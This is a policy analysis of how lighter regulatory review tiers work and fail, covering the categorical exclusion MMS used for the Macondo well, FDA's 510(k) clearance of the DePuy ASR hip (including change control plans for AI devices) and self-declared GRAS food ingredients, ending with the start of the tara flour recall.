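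MMS had come closer to recognizing the danger in a 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling in general. It estimated that controlling a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, partly because few rigs could drill a relief well (a second well that intercepts the first) at such depths. The Macondo leak lasted about that long. MMS recommended more research in 2000 but concluded that an underwater release was very unlikely and that no drilling decision needed to wait for the results. Researchers published several relevant studies over the next few years, but MMS used none of them in its 2007 reviews.

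Courts had allowed MMS to keep its early reviews fairly general. In cases about Alaska, judges reasoned that nobody could say much about a large spill when the government was only selling leases, and that closer study would follow as drilling approached. Alexander observes, however, that MMS did not analyze a possible spill any further when BP was about to drill at Macondo. She also doubts that earlier study of the effects could justify an exclusion, which is meant for actions without significant effects.

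### How an exclusion from the 1980s reached deep water

The exclusion covered exploration and production plans in the central and western Gulf. The Council on Environmental Quality dates the exclusions that MMS used for Macondo to 1981 and 1986, while Alexander traces the one for exploration plans to guidelines that a predecessor of MMS apparently wrote in 1978. By 1986 companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, and by 2010 the number was 3,754. Most of the deepwater drilling that made the exclusion risky therefore came after officials had written it.

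MMS said it had assessed hundreds of Gulf wells without once finding that it needed an impact statement. Such a record is normally good support for an exclusion, but an MMS report that Alexander cites dates the first drilling in 3,000 to 5,000 feet of water to the late 1990s. If so, none of the assessments that could have supported the original exclusion covered a well in water as deep as Macondo's.

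The drafters had anticipated part of the problem and made exceptions for facilities in "relatively untested deep water", for those "utilizing new or unusual technology", and for remote or biologically sensitive areas, among others. But they did not specify what depth counted as deep, or how to decide when deep water was no longer untested. After companies had drilled hundreds of wells there, an official could reasonably regard deep water as familiar. The companies had much less experience of stopping a blowout, however, and in 2000 MMS knew of no major blowout in the deep waters of the Gulf.

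MMS had a procedure for catching unusual cases. A coordinator used mapping software to compare each plan with preset triggers, and specialists then checked particular resources. For Macondo, they considered shipwrecks and the animal communities around seabed seeps. According to Alexander, the documents do not identify the exclusion that MMS used, and they mention none of the department's other exceptions. They therefore give no reason for treating water nearly 5,000 feet deep as tested.

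Two of the department-wide exceptions (the override described in the previous section) might also have applied, one for "highly uncertain and potentially significant environmental effects" and one for harm to endangered species. In its assessment of the lease sale, MMS had predicted that activity there would kill about 180 sea turtles over 40 years. Alexander thinks a court could have found that either exception ruled out the exclusion, but no court had examined the question when she wrote.

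Macondo was an ordinary case for MMS. In a published panel discussion, *Modernizing the NEPA Process in the Context of the Gulf Disaster* (McElfish, Goldberg and colleagues, 2010), the environmental lawyer Monica Goldberg counted 174 exploration plans filed in the Gulf during the previous year. MMS had given 134 of them only an exclusion review. She blamed this partly on the legal deadline of 30 days for deciding on an exploration plan, which she thought made an assessment almost impossible. The deadline cannot be the whole explanation, because MMS prepared assessments for Arctic exploration plans under the same law.

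BP also needed permits to drill. MMS approved four for Macondo under a second exclusion, which covered any well that an approved plan already described. BP applied for the last one on 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion, and received it the same day.

### The larger spill in BP's own plan

In its exploration plan, BP estimated a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, which was very different from the estimates in the government's reviews, and said its regional response plan equipped it to handle 300,000. While the environmental reviewers worked on the exclusion, another MMS office compared the worst case with BP's capacity to respond. The Council on Environmental Quality found none of this information in MMS's environmental or decision documents.

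The well released about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 towards the end. At the initial rate, it passed the 4,600 barrels considered in the environmental reviews in less than two hours. BP's own estimate of the flow was higher than the actual rate, but the company badly overestimated its ability to respond. The leak never exceeded about a fifth of the volume that BP had claimed it could handle.

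Neither set of figures received a proper environmental review. Alexander found no sign that MMS had examined the response plan's environmental effects when approving it, although fighting a large spill could involve burning oil at sea or spreading chemical dispersants. In 2008, MMS had also issued a notice excusing many Gulf operators from describing how a blowout might unfold. BP stated in its plan that it did not have to provide this description, and MMS did not withdraw that part of the notice until June 2010.

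### The reforms of 2010 and what became of them

MMS kept using the exclusion after the rig exploded. Within four weeks, the agency had applied it to three more exploration plans covering 11 wells in over 4,300 feet of water, according to an exhibit in a lawsuit that Goldberg described to the panel.

The Council on Environmental Quality reported on 16 August 2010 that MMS had put considerable effort into environmental studies but had not carried what it learned from one stage to the next. It also found that the exclusion reviews had no way to incorporate the earlier analysis of spills. With lawsuits pending, the Council did not judge whether any particular review had been adequate. It recommended that the agency reconsider its offshore exclusions, study unlikely but catastrophic spills, and keep asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit.

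On the same day, the Department of the Interior restricted the exclusions to activities with limited environmental risk and promised a comprehensive review, as it announced in *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010). Michael Bromwich, the new head of the agency, told his staff not to use the exclusions for deepwater drilling similar to the Deepwater Horizon's, even after a temporary ban on such drilling ended. His directive barred the exclusion for plans that used a subsea blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed for sealing a well. This was a much clearer test than "relatively untested deep water", because an official can see from the plan whether a well will have a subsea blowout preventer.

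The promised review seems to have lapsed. The agency asked for comments in October 2010 and received 21 letters and 3,264 copies of one electronic message. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which took over the environmental reviews, reports no result in its account of the process. In 2024, BOEM still listed the exclusions from the 1980s as current.

The practice did change, however. BOEM still prepares assessments for deepwater exploration plans, including one of BP's in June 2026. It also assessed a well that LLOG Exploration proposed in 4,198 feet of water, in the same part of the Gulf as Macondo. According to BOEM's *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. N-10270* (2026), LLOG first submitted its plan on 21 May. BOEM treated the plan as complete on 24 July, which started the 30-day period set by law, and finished the assessment 12 days later, on 5 August.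 The Council had suggested in 2010 that the agency use its control over when the 30 days begin. Assessments were therefore feasible without a change in the law, at least where officials could build on existing studies.

These studies now include a separate catastrophic spill analysis, which BOEM last revised in 2021. Most of the protection still depends on agency policy rather than on a rewritten exclusion, so a later administration could probably drop it fairly easily. Exclusions also remain in use offshore. The National Law Review reports that BOEM plans to use its 2025 impact statement for the Gulf partly to check for extraordinary circumstances before applying an exclusion.

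Interior's latest national five-year proposal includes 34 offshore lease sales between 2026 and 2031. E&E News' *Interior skips NEPA analysis for offshore drilling expansion* reports that the department will forgo the environmental analysis it has done for such programs for decades. That analysis was the first and most general of the four reviews that preceded Macondo, so its loss matters less than a return to exclusions for exploration plans would.

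### Would an assessment have prevented the disaster?

Goldberg told the panel that there was "no way to know" whether complying with NEPA would have prevented the disaster. An assessment had a better chance of shortening the spill than of preventing the blowout.

There is good reason to doubt that an assessment would have prevented the blowout. Its writers would have started from the 2007 statements, which assumed a spill of 4,600 barrels, and would probably have reached the usual finding of no new significant impact. MMS checked the well's design separately, when BP applied for permits to drill. Investigators later blamed a failed cement seal and a pressure test that the crew misread in the last hours before the explosion. An environmental reviewer in the spring of 2009 could not have foreseen either. The LLOG assessment supports this view. BOEM had a study of catastrophic spills to draw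 on, but attached no conditions about cement. Its conditions dealt with matters such as marine debris, collisions with whales and the treatment of stranded or injured turtles.

The law also made it hard for MMS to reject exploration plans. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* notes that the government could block one only by showing that drilling "would probably cause serious harm". A one-in-several-thousand chance of a blowout does not meet that test, however thoroughly officials have studied it.

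Goldberg argued that an assessment that took unlikely catastrophes seriously could have led MMS to impose extra safety requirements on Macondo and similar deepwater wells. A reviewer who combined BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day with the 2000 estimate that stopping a blowout could take up to 120 days would have found a possible spill of over 19 million barrels, and would have had reason to ask how BP planned to stop the flow. In 2000 MMS had considered a rule requiring operators to show they had access to a rig for drilling a relief well. If it had gone further and required ready-made equipment for capping a deep well, the blowout might still have happened, but the leak could have been much shorter.

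An assessment would also have given opponents something to challenge. MMS prepared one for an exploration plan in the Beaufort Sea, off Alaska, and a federal appeals court found it inadequate in 2008. MMS later revoked its approval of the plan, and the court withdrew its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. A similar challenge was less likely in the Gulf, where Goldberg searched for lawsuits over the many earlier assessments and found none.

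The kind of assessment MMS usually wrote would probably not have saved the rig. A more thorough one might have limited the spill, but only if MMS had been willing to impose new requirements on the industry.

The exclusion could still have been a mistake, because the review rule in the first section does not require reviews to prevent most disasters. If each of the 134 excluded plans had needed an assessment at $65,000, the Department of Energy's median payment to contractors for one, the assessments would have cost $8.7 million a year. Even if staff time and delay had raised the cost tenfold, to $87 million, preventing one $65 billion disaster about every 750 years would have covered it. The Gulf had one such disaster in American waters in the 36 years of deepwater drilling up to 2010. At that rate, the assessments needed to prevent only about one in 20 such disasters to cover their cost.

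This estimate is rough because one disaster is weak evidence of the true rate, and BP's bill includes fines, which are not a loss to society as a whole, and omits losses that BP never compensated. If disasters on this scale are really five times rarer, assessments would have to prevent about one in four. Reviews that simply repeated the 4,600-barrel spill figure might not have prevented even one in 20.

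## Medical device classes and clearance by comparison

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. By its count, it regulated 264,670 of them in 2025, from tongue depressors to pacemakers. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, any type of device that was not already on sale in May 1976 starts in the highest risk class and needs full review. This default is the opposite of a categorical exclusion, because the maker has to get its device out of the top tier to avoid full review. Most makers do this by showing that their device is much like one already on the market.

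### Three classes and four routes to market

FDA assigns types of devices to classes by regulation, usually after hearing from an advisory panel. A manufacturer then argues that its product belongs to one of those types. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, which must meet general rules on labeling and manufacturing. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps, for which FDA can add "special controls" such as a performance standard. Class III covers devices that keep patients alive or could seriously hurt them, and devices too poorly understood to place in a lower class.

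Most class I devices and some class II devices are exempt from review before sale. Manufacturers decide for themselves whether a product fits an exempt type, but they must still register with FDA and list what they sell. FDA therefore has a list of exempt products, which anyone auditing an exempt tier needs.

Most other class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), which is the full review. The maker must prove with scientific evidence that the device is reasonably safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate but are not risky enough for class III. If FDA agrees, it creates a new class I or II type, and later makers can use the device as their predicate.

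| Route | What the maker must show before sale | Authorizations in 2025 | Review time | Standard fee, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | – | – | – |
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a predicate, mostly with laboratory tests | 3,238 | 146 days on average | $26,067 |
| De Novo | That general or special controls make the device safe and effective | 27 | Goal of 150 days | $173,782 |
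| PMA | Safety and effectiveness, normally with clinical data | 41 | Goal of 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | $579,272 |

The yearly counts come from a database search by the consultancy Emergo by UL. The average time is from *FDA 510(k) Clearances*, an online compilation of FDA's files that lists slightly fewer clearances, 3,195, the slowest of which took 865 days. The goals can't be compared directly with that average because they exclude the time applicants take to answer FDA's questions. In its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, FDA reported meeting nearly all its review goals for the two previous years. It missed the goals for total time to decision on 510(k)s received in 2024 and on PMAs received in 2023.

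About 98% of the authorizations in the table were 510(k) clearances. Makers have good reason to prefer that route even apart from the fee. When FDA proposed moving one type of hip implant from 510(k) clearance to PMA, it estimated in the Federal Register (2013) that each application would take about 346 hours of paperwork instead of 45. A clinical trial, which makers seldom need for a 510(k), can cost far more than the paperwork or the fee.

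### How FDA judges equivalence

A 510(k) review has four steps:

1. The maker names one or more predicates that are legally on the market. A predicate can be a device from before 1976 or one that FDA cleared later by comparison with something else.
2. FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use.
3. FDA compares the technology, such as the materials, the design and the source of energy. If there are differences, it asks whether they raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness.
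4. If they do not, the maker's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device that fails the comparison stays in class III. Its maker can then apply for PMA or, if the risk is low enough, make a De Novo request.

The test compares a new device with a predicate, so a clearance is only as informative as what is known about that predicate. Many predicates never had a clinical trial, because they were themselves cleared by comparison with earlier devices. Some were already on sale in 1976, when the law let existing products stay on the market. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) point out in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that a maker can use a predicate that another company has voluntarily recalled, unless FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it unlawful.

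Small differences can add up along such a chain. Suppose 4% of patients who receive a certain hip implant need a repeat operation within five years, and each new model fails 10% more often than its predicate. The first successor would then fail in 4.4% of patients. No laboratory test would reveal the difference, and a trial would need tens of thousands of patients to detect it. After ten such steps the failure rate would be 10.4%, although each maker could truthfully have said that its hip was about as good as the previous one.

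Real chains can easily be that long. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, a study in *JAMA*, found that a device's newest predicate was 3.6 years old on average and its oldest 7.4 years. At that pace, a device cleared in 2026 would be seven to fourteen generations away from 1976. Most changes along the way are presumably improvements, but neither the maker nor FDA can tell from the comparison whether a chain has led to a better device or a worse one.

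Makers can also combine predicates, citing one device as the precedent for one component and another device as the precedent for a second. The combination may be new even if every component has a precedent.

### The DePuy ASR hip

An artificial hip has a metal or ceramic ball that turns in a cup. The cup's usual plastic lining wears down faster in young, active patients, so in the 1990s manufacturers returned to an older design, a metal ball in a metal cup. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of its metal-on-metal hip, the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR). In the resurfacing version, the surgeon caps the patient's own thigh bone. In the total replacement, the ASR XL, the ball sits on a metal stem inside the bone. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, a study of patients' experiences, about 93,000 people worldwide received one or the other between July 2003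 and August 2010.

Metal-on-metal total hips had been in class III since 1987, when FDA overruled a panel that thought a performance standard would be enough. But the law allowed types of device from before 1976 to keep using the 510(k) route, a review meant for a lower tier, until FDA called for PMA applications. In 1990 Congress told the agency to draw up a schedule for finishing this transition. In 2001 another panel voted five to two to keep the hips in class III, partly because nobody knew the long-term effects of the tiny metal particles they shed. FDA agreed but left the 510(k) route open. Ardaugh and colleagues note that 19 types of class III device could still use it at the end of 2012.

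DePuy obtained its first clearance for the ASR total hip in August 2005 and added larger sizes in July 2008. Innolitics' *K080991* reproduces the file for the larger sizes, in which DePuy listed seven predicates:

- two earlier ASR cup systems;
- a metal-on-metal hip from a competitor, Wright Medical;
- two adapters for joining the ball to the stem;
- two stems.

DePuy called the new cups a "line extension" that raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The summary was three pages long, and FDA cleared the cups 86 days after receiving the application. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, found no clinical data in the file.

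This was normal for such hips. FDA (2004) published a summary for a metal-on-metal hip from another manufacturer, Biomet, in which the entries for both clinical and non-clinical testing read "None provided".

The larger sizes may have mattered a great deal. The earlier clearance covered balls of 39 to 55 millimeters, and the extension went up to 63. FDA's 2013 proposal in the Federal Register cited a British study in which metal-on-metal hips with larger balls failed more often. For this design, larger size was a sign of risk, even though size looked like the most harmless thing a maker could change. FDA also acknowledged that laboratory tests could underestimate wear by a factor of ten, so even a long series of them might not have revealed the problem.

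Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cups and 15 balls and sleeves. The earliest were metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, such as the McKee-Farrar and the Ring, which surgeons had largely stopped using. Nobody had run a trial of the ASR XL itself before FDA cleared it.

FDA considered resurfacing a new technique, so the resurfacing version of the ASR had no suitable predicate and DePuy had to apply for PMA. In August 2009 FDA told the company in a confidential letter that its evidence of safety and effectiveness was inadequate, and the device never went on sale in the United States. By then the ASR XL, which had essentially the same ball and cup, had been on the American market for four years. This is only one case, but it isolates the effect of the regulatory route better than most statistics can, because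 the same company took nearly the same joint through both routes.

However, full review did not guarantee a rigorous trial. FDA had approved a competing resurfacing device, the Birmingham hip, largely on results from the patients of the surgeon who invented it. Only three of five panel members had supported the application.

### Failure, recall and a late correction

Registries that record every hip operation in a country found the problem. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British press coverage, dates the Australian registry's first report of high revision rates for the ASR to 2007. A revision is a repeat operation to replace part or all of the implant. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the first warning specifically about the ASR XL came in September 2008, two months after FDA cleared the larger sizes. DePuy withdrew the hip from Australia in 2009, citing falling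 demand. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed a revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hips together. DePuy then recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010.

The resurfacing version also did badly. A hospital study, *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*, cites Australian figures showing a five-year revision rate of 10.9%, against 4% for other resurfacing devices. If patients everywhere fared like those in the registries, the ASR led to roughly 6,500 to 9,300 more repeat operations within five years than comparable hip implants would have. Metal particles can also destroy tissue around the joint and release cobalt and chromium into the blood.

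The ASR was unusually bad even among metal-on-metal hips, which as a group did worse than hips made of other materials. FDA's 2013 proposal cites Australian figures showing that 6.3% of all metal-on-metal hips needed revision within seven years, compared with about 4% of hips made of other materials. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reported that over 500,000 American patients had metal-on-metal hips and that one type had failed in nearly half of patients after six years.

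A fairly small trial could have detected a difference as large as the ASR XL's. With about 115 patients in each of two groups, a trial has an 80% chance of telling a 13% failure rate from a 3% one, but it has to follow the patients for five years. If the rates after two years were, say, 4% and 1%, a two-year trial would need about 425 patients per group. For hips that fail slowly, regulators therefore have to either wait years for results or require a much larger trial.

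FDA closed the 510(k) route for these hips with a February 2016 order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval*. Makers had until 18 May of that year to apply for PMA or stop selling. They now had to go through the review meant for class III devices, though the hips had already been in that class for 29 years, so it is wrong to call the change a reclassification, as people sometimes do.

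### What recall statistics show

Recall classes run in the opposite direction from device classes. A Class I recall is the most serious, for faults that could well kill or badly injure someone, and Class III is the mildest. A recall does not always take a product off the market, because FDA also uses the term when a company corrects a product's software or instructions.

The *JAMA* study of predicates covered 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, using a program to extract the predicates cited in each application. By the end of 2020, companies had issued Class I or II recalls for 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. A device whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls was 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than one whose predicates had none, although the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points. Devices with more predicates also had more recalls, and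 those with older predicates had slightly fewer.

The effect is large, but only 0.8% of the sample, about 280 devices, had predicates with that many ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the whole difference, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalled devices.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), which *JAMA* published on the same day, covers only Class I recalls. Researchers from Yale, Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco started with 156 cleared devices that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. They also identified 265 later devices whose makers had used the recalled devices as predicates. Compared with matched controls, devices with a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall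 (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a strong association, but it does not prove that the predicate was the cause. A company with poor quality control may produce several faulty generations, and some types of device may be harder to make safely. Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees* reports that only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had already been recalled when FDA cleared the next device. A ban on recalled predicates would therefore miss most of these pairs unless FDA also re-examined the descendants whenever a company recalled a predicate.

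Both studies compare cleared devices with each other. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, compared the two routes. They followed all 28,246 devices that FDA cleared from 2008 to 2017 and all 310 that it newly approved through PMA, until the end of 2019. They had expected the cleared devices to do worse, but found the reverse:

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
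|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |

Earlier researchers had found the opposite. In one study, cleared devices were 11.5 times more likely to be recalled than approved ones. Dubin and colleagues think some of these researchers counted every PMA supplement, an application to change an approved device, as a separate device. There are so many supplements that this would make approved devices look much safer than they were. But leaving the supplements out may distort the comparison the other way. In Dubin and colleagues' study, an approved device with 50 supplements counts once, and a fault in any version counts against it. A cleared device usually gets a new number with each major change, so it then counts as a new device.

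FDA reserves PMA for riskier devices and watches them more closely afterwards, so it is more likely to discover their faults. The figures therefore do not show that full review makes devices more dangerous. Measuring the effect of the review itself would require comparing equally risky devices that took different routes, as the two versions of the ASR did.

Recalls are also a poor measure of harm. FDA classified the ASR XL recall as Class II (*Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011). Dubin and colleagues contrast it with a surgical stapler that FDA cleared in the same year, which had a Class I recall but did far less damage to public health. Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, left the market after years of safety complaints without any formal recall. Recall rates can show where companies and regulators have found faults and which groups of devices deserve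 a closer look, but counting the patients hurt requires a source like the hip registries.

### Who reviews a changed device

The maker of a cleared device decides whether a change needs a new clearance. FDA's rules require one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. Otherwise the maker keeps its reasoning on file and sells the changed device. FDA normally sees that record only if an inspector asks for it. As with other self-classification, the maker has the usual incentive to pick the lighter tier, and there is no public count of how often makers decide they don't need to apply.

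Makers of approved devices have less freedom, because they must submit a supplement for most changes that affect safety. FDA can settle a minor design change in a single meeting with the company, while a major redesign or a new use requires substantial clinical data. Emergo by UL counted 2,210 approved supplements in 2025, compared with 41 new PMAs. Even on the strictest route, a device can over the years come to differ greatly from the version tested in patients. Dubin and colleagues mention the Sprint Fidelis, a wire for implanted defibrillators, which was recalled because of a change that its maker had introduced through a supplement.

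AI software makes the problem more pressing because its developers may want to retrain it several times a year. Clearance takes an average of 146 days, so a company with quarterly updates would have the next version ready before FDA had ruled on the last. FDA has authorized more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices, according to a figure quoted by Emergo by UL.

In December 2022 Congress gave FDA explicit power to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Two years later FDA completed its guidance for AI devices, which says a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, but has to submit anything outside the plan in the usual way.

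In a hypothetical case, the maker of a program that marks possible tumors on chest scans might plan to retrain it every quarter with images from new types of scanner. The protocol could require each version to find at least 92% of the tumors in a fixed set of test images, never used for training, without raising more false alarms than the original. If a version found only 90%, the maker could not release it under the plan.

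If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, ten updates could lose ten points, just as the hips in the earlier example got a little worse each time. A fixed threshold prevents this as long as the test images still resemble those of the patients. The 2022 law also limits drift between products. Another maker can use a device with a change control plan as a predicate, but must compare its device with the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan.

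Some software is not subject to device review. Since 2016 the law has excluded programs that advise doctors if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently check the basis for the advice. In January 2026 FDA revised two guidance documents to let more products avoid review. FDA had previously expected advisory software to offer a list of options, but it no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software for giving only one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The agency also clarified that some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure can count as wellness products if their makers do not promote them for diagnosing or treating disease. The proxy here is the company's claims about the product, so two watches with the same sensor can fall in different tiers.

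The next user-fee agreement between FDA and industry, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032, may bring more changes. Innolitics' *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* reports that the June 2026 draft is the first to name generative and agentic AI as areas for which FDA will hire staff and develop review policy. The draft does not by itself move any product to a different tier.

### The case for 510(k) clearance, and proposals to change it

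The best argument for the 510(k) route is that medical devices usually improve in small steps. A surgeon finds that a handle slips or a screw is too short, and the manufacturer changes it a few months later. If every such change needed a trial, patients would wait years for obvious improvements, and many small companies would not attempt them. Nearly 89% of the devices in the *JAMA* study had no Class I or II recall during the study period. In Schmitt (2023), *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are ‘warning shot’*, Eric Henry, an adviser to device companies, argues that companies often fix the fault behind a recall, so a recalled predicate may be sound by the time somebody copies it. He still advises makers to keep watching their predicates for new problems.

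Patients can also sue over a cleared device more easily than over an approved one. According to FDA's 2016 order, the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over the design of a 510(k) device in 1996, but in 2008 it blocked similar claims over a device with PMA because FDA had fixed that device's specifications. The threat of lawsuits gives makers a reason to be careful even when review is light. In 2013, after the patients already had the implants, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims over the ASR, or roughly $310,000 each.

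Critics disagree about how much of the system to replace. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy, concluded that equivalence to a predicate was not enough to establish safety and recommended phasing out the 510(k) route. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR's ancestry, accepts lighter review for lower-risk devices but wants randomized trials for every high-risk device. She notes in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even PMA does not always require a randomized trial. Dubin and colleagues cite a finding that only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomized.

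Under the review rule from the first section, this disagreement depends on how common bad designs are, how large a loss each repeat operation is, and how much patients lose by waiting. Suppose a company expects to sell a new hip to 30,000 patients, and a bad design would cause repeat operations in an extra 10% of them. A trial would cost $15 million and catch 80% of bad designs. If each of the 3,000 extra operations costs $50,000, the loss is $150 million, and a trial pays for itself only if more than one design in eight is that bad. If each operation is instead valued at the $310,000 of the ASR settlement, the loss is $930 million, and the break-even falls to about one design in 50. The $15 million excludes the loss to patients who wait longer for a better hip, and including it would raise the break-even.

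Trials therefore make most sense for implants, which many people receive and surgeons cannot easily remove, and little sense for a new scalpel handle. The 1976 law already made roughly this distinction, but metal-on-metal hips were cleared without the trials it called for because FDA took decades to finish the transition to the new rules.

Congress could make narrower reforms that keep the comparison but bar makers from relying on predicates that companies withdrew for safety reasons, or from combining several devices into one precedent. Joseph Ross of Yale, a co-author of the study of Class I recalls, told Fierce Biotech that stopping the use of recalled predicates would take a change in the law. FDA announced plans in 2018 to modernize the 510(k) route, but Schmitt reports that any major overhaul would also have to come from Congress.

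Better surveillance might achieve more at lower cost. Dubin and colleagues support linking each implant's identification number to patients' health records, and possibly to registries, so that failures show up without anyone having to report them. Australia's registry warned about the ASR at least two years before the worldwide recall. A regulator could let surgeons implant a new hip in a few hundred registered patients first, and release it generally only if the early results were good. This would provide much of the information from a trial while letting some patients have the hip straight away, but it works only if somebody has the authority to stop sales when the early results are bad. DePuy kept selling the ASR in other countries after withdrawing it from Australia, even though the warnings were public.

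## Food ingredients that companies declare safe themselves

In the United States, a company that wants to add a new substance to food normally needs FDA's approval first. Substances that are "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) are exempt, and a company may decide for itself that its substance qualifies. The company doesn't have to tell FDA anything, whereas the maker of an exempt medical device must at least register and list its product with the agency.

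### From vinegar to new proteins

Congress created the approval requirement and the exemption together in 1958. The law treats almost anything a company deliberately adds to food as an additive, so without the exemption bakers would have needed approval for flour. *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that people originally understood the exemption to cover common ingredients such as flour and vinegar.

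FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* lists two ways for a substance to qualify as GRAS. Either it has a substantial history of use in food before 1958, or qualified experts agree that scientific evidence has shown it to be safe for its intended use. The second way has no cutoff date, so it is open to new proteins and sweeteners.

FDA used to confirm companies' safety conclusions through a petition process, which took a lot of staff time. In 1997 it proposed replacing the petitions with voluntary notices. GAO found in 2010 that voluntary notices left persistent gaps in what FDA and the public knew. FDA still kept the notices voluntary in its 2016 final rule, saying it had no express legal authority to require even basic information. A federal court upheld that decision in 2021.

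### How a company reaches its decision

Suppose a company wants to put a powder made from the seeds of a tropical tree into frozen meals. It would go through roughly four steps:

1. It specifies the use, meaning which foods will contain the powder and how much. A substance can be GRAS for one use and not for another.
2. It gathers evidence. For a new substance, the law demands the same quantity and quality of evidence as FDA would need to approve an additive. The evidence must be generally available to experts, which ordinarily means published.
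3. It establishes that qualified experts agree there is a reasonable certainty of no harm. To do so it may convene a panel, whose members it chooses and pays.
4. It decides whether to notify FDA.

On paper, the exempt tier has as strict a standard of evidence as full review, but the company applies it instead of FDA. The proxy for safety is agreement among experts, which is harder to observe than the size of a building project, and the company that wants to sell the ingredient reports what the experts think. Panel members who hope for more work have a reason to agree with the company. If they object anyway, the company can look for other experts and need not tell any regulator about the first group. FDA has published guidance on convening a panel, but its notice on the paperwork involved, FDA (2025), describes the activities in that guidance as "recommended".

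The decision whether to notify makes a large difference to what anybody else can check:

| | Additive approval | GRAS with a notice | GRAS without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the use is safe | FDA | The company, though FDA may object | The company |
| Can sales begin before FDA answers? | No | Yes | There is nothing to answer |
| What the public can see | A regulation allowing the use | The notice and FDA's reply | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |

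FDA aims to evaluate a notice within 180 days. It may reply that it has no questions, that the notice doesn't adequately support the company's safety conclusion, or that it has stopped evaluating the notice. Some products have stayed on the market after FDA stopped evaluating their notices, which the agency now cites as one reason for reform. A notice is therefore much weaker than approval, but it gives FDA's scientists the evidence and a chance to object.

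If a company doesn't notify FDA about an ingredient, the agency may first learn of it when people fall ill. Competition authorities can likewise be unaware of mergers too small to report, and the EU lets companies assess many of their own AI systems. In those cases too, the regulator can act only on what it finds out.

### How many ingredients went unreported

Nobody can count the ingredients that companies haven't notified FDA about, because no register lists them. Holland & Knight put the number at 1,000 or more in human food as of 2011. FDA estimates that more than 1,000 substances now on the market could use a proposed shortcut for ingredients that companies cleared themselves (Mondaq, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). Both figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

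FDA had filed a little over 1,200 GRAS notices by March 2025, or 40 to 50 a year since 1997. If notices became compulsory, the agency would expect 194 a year for human food, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* (2026). Some of the increase may come from packaging materials or new uses of old ingredients, and the recent yearly number may be above the long-run average. Even so, the gap is rough evidence that companies have not told FDA about a large share of their safety decisions, perhaps most of them.

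### Tara flour

Between 28 April and 17 June 2022, Daily Harvest, a company that delivers frozen meals, distributed about 28,000 pouches of its new French Lentil + Leek Crumbles. One ingredient was tara flour, a protein-rich powder made from the seed germ of a South American tree. The company recalled all the pouches because customers were reporting severe stomach pain and liver trouble.

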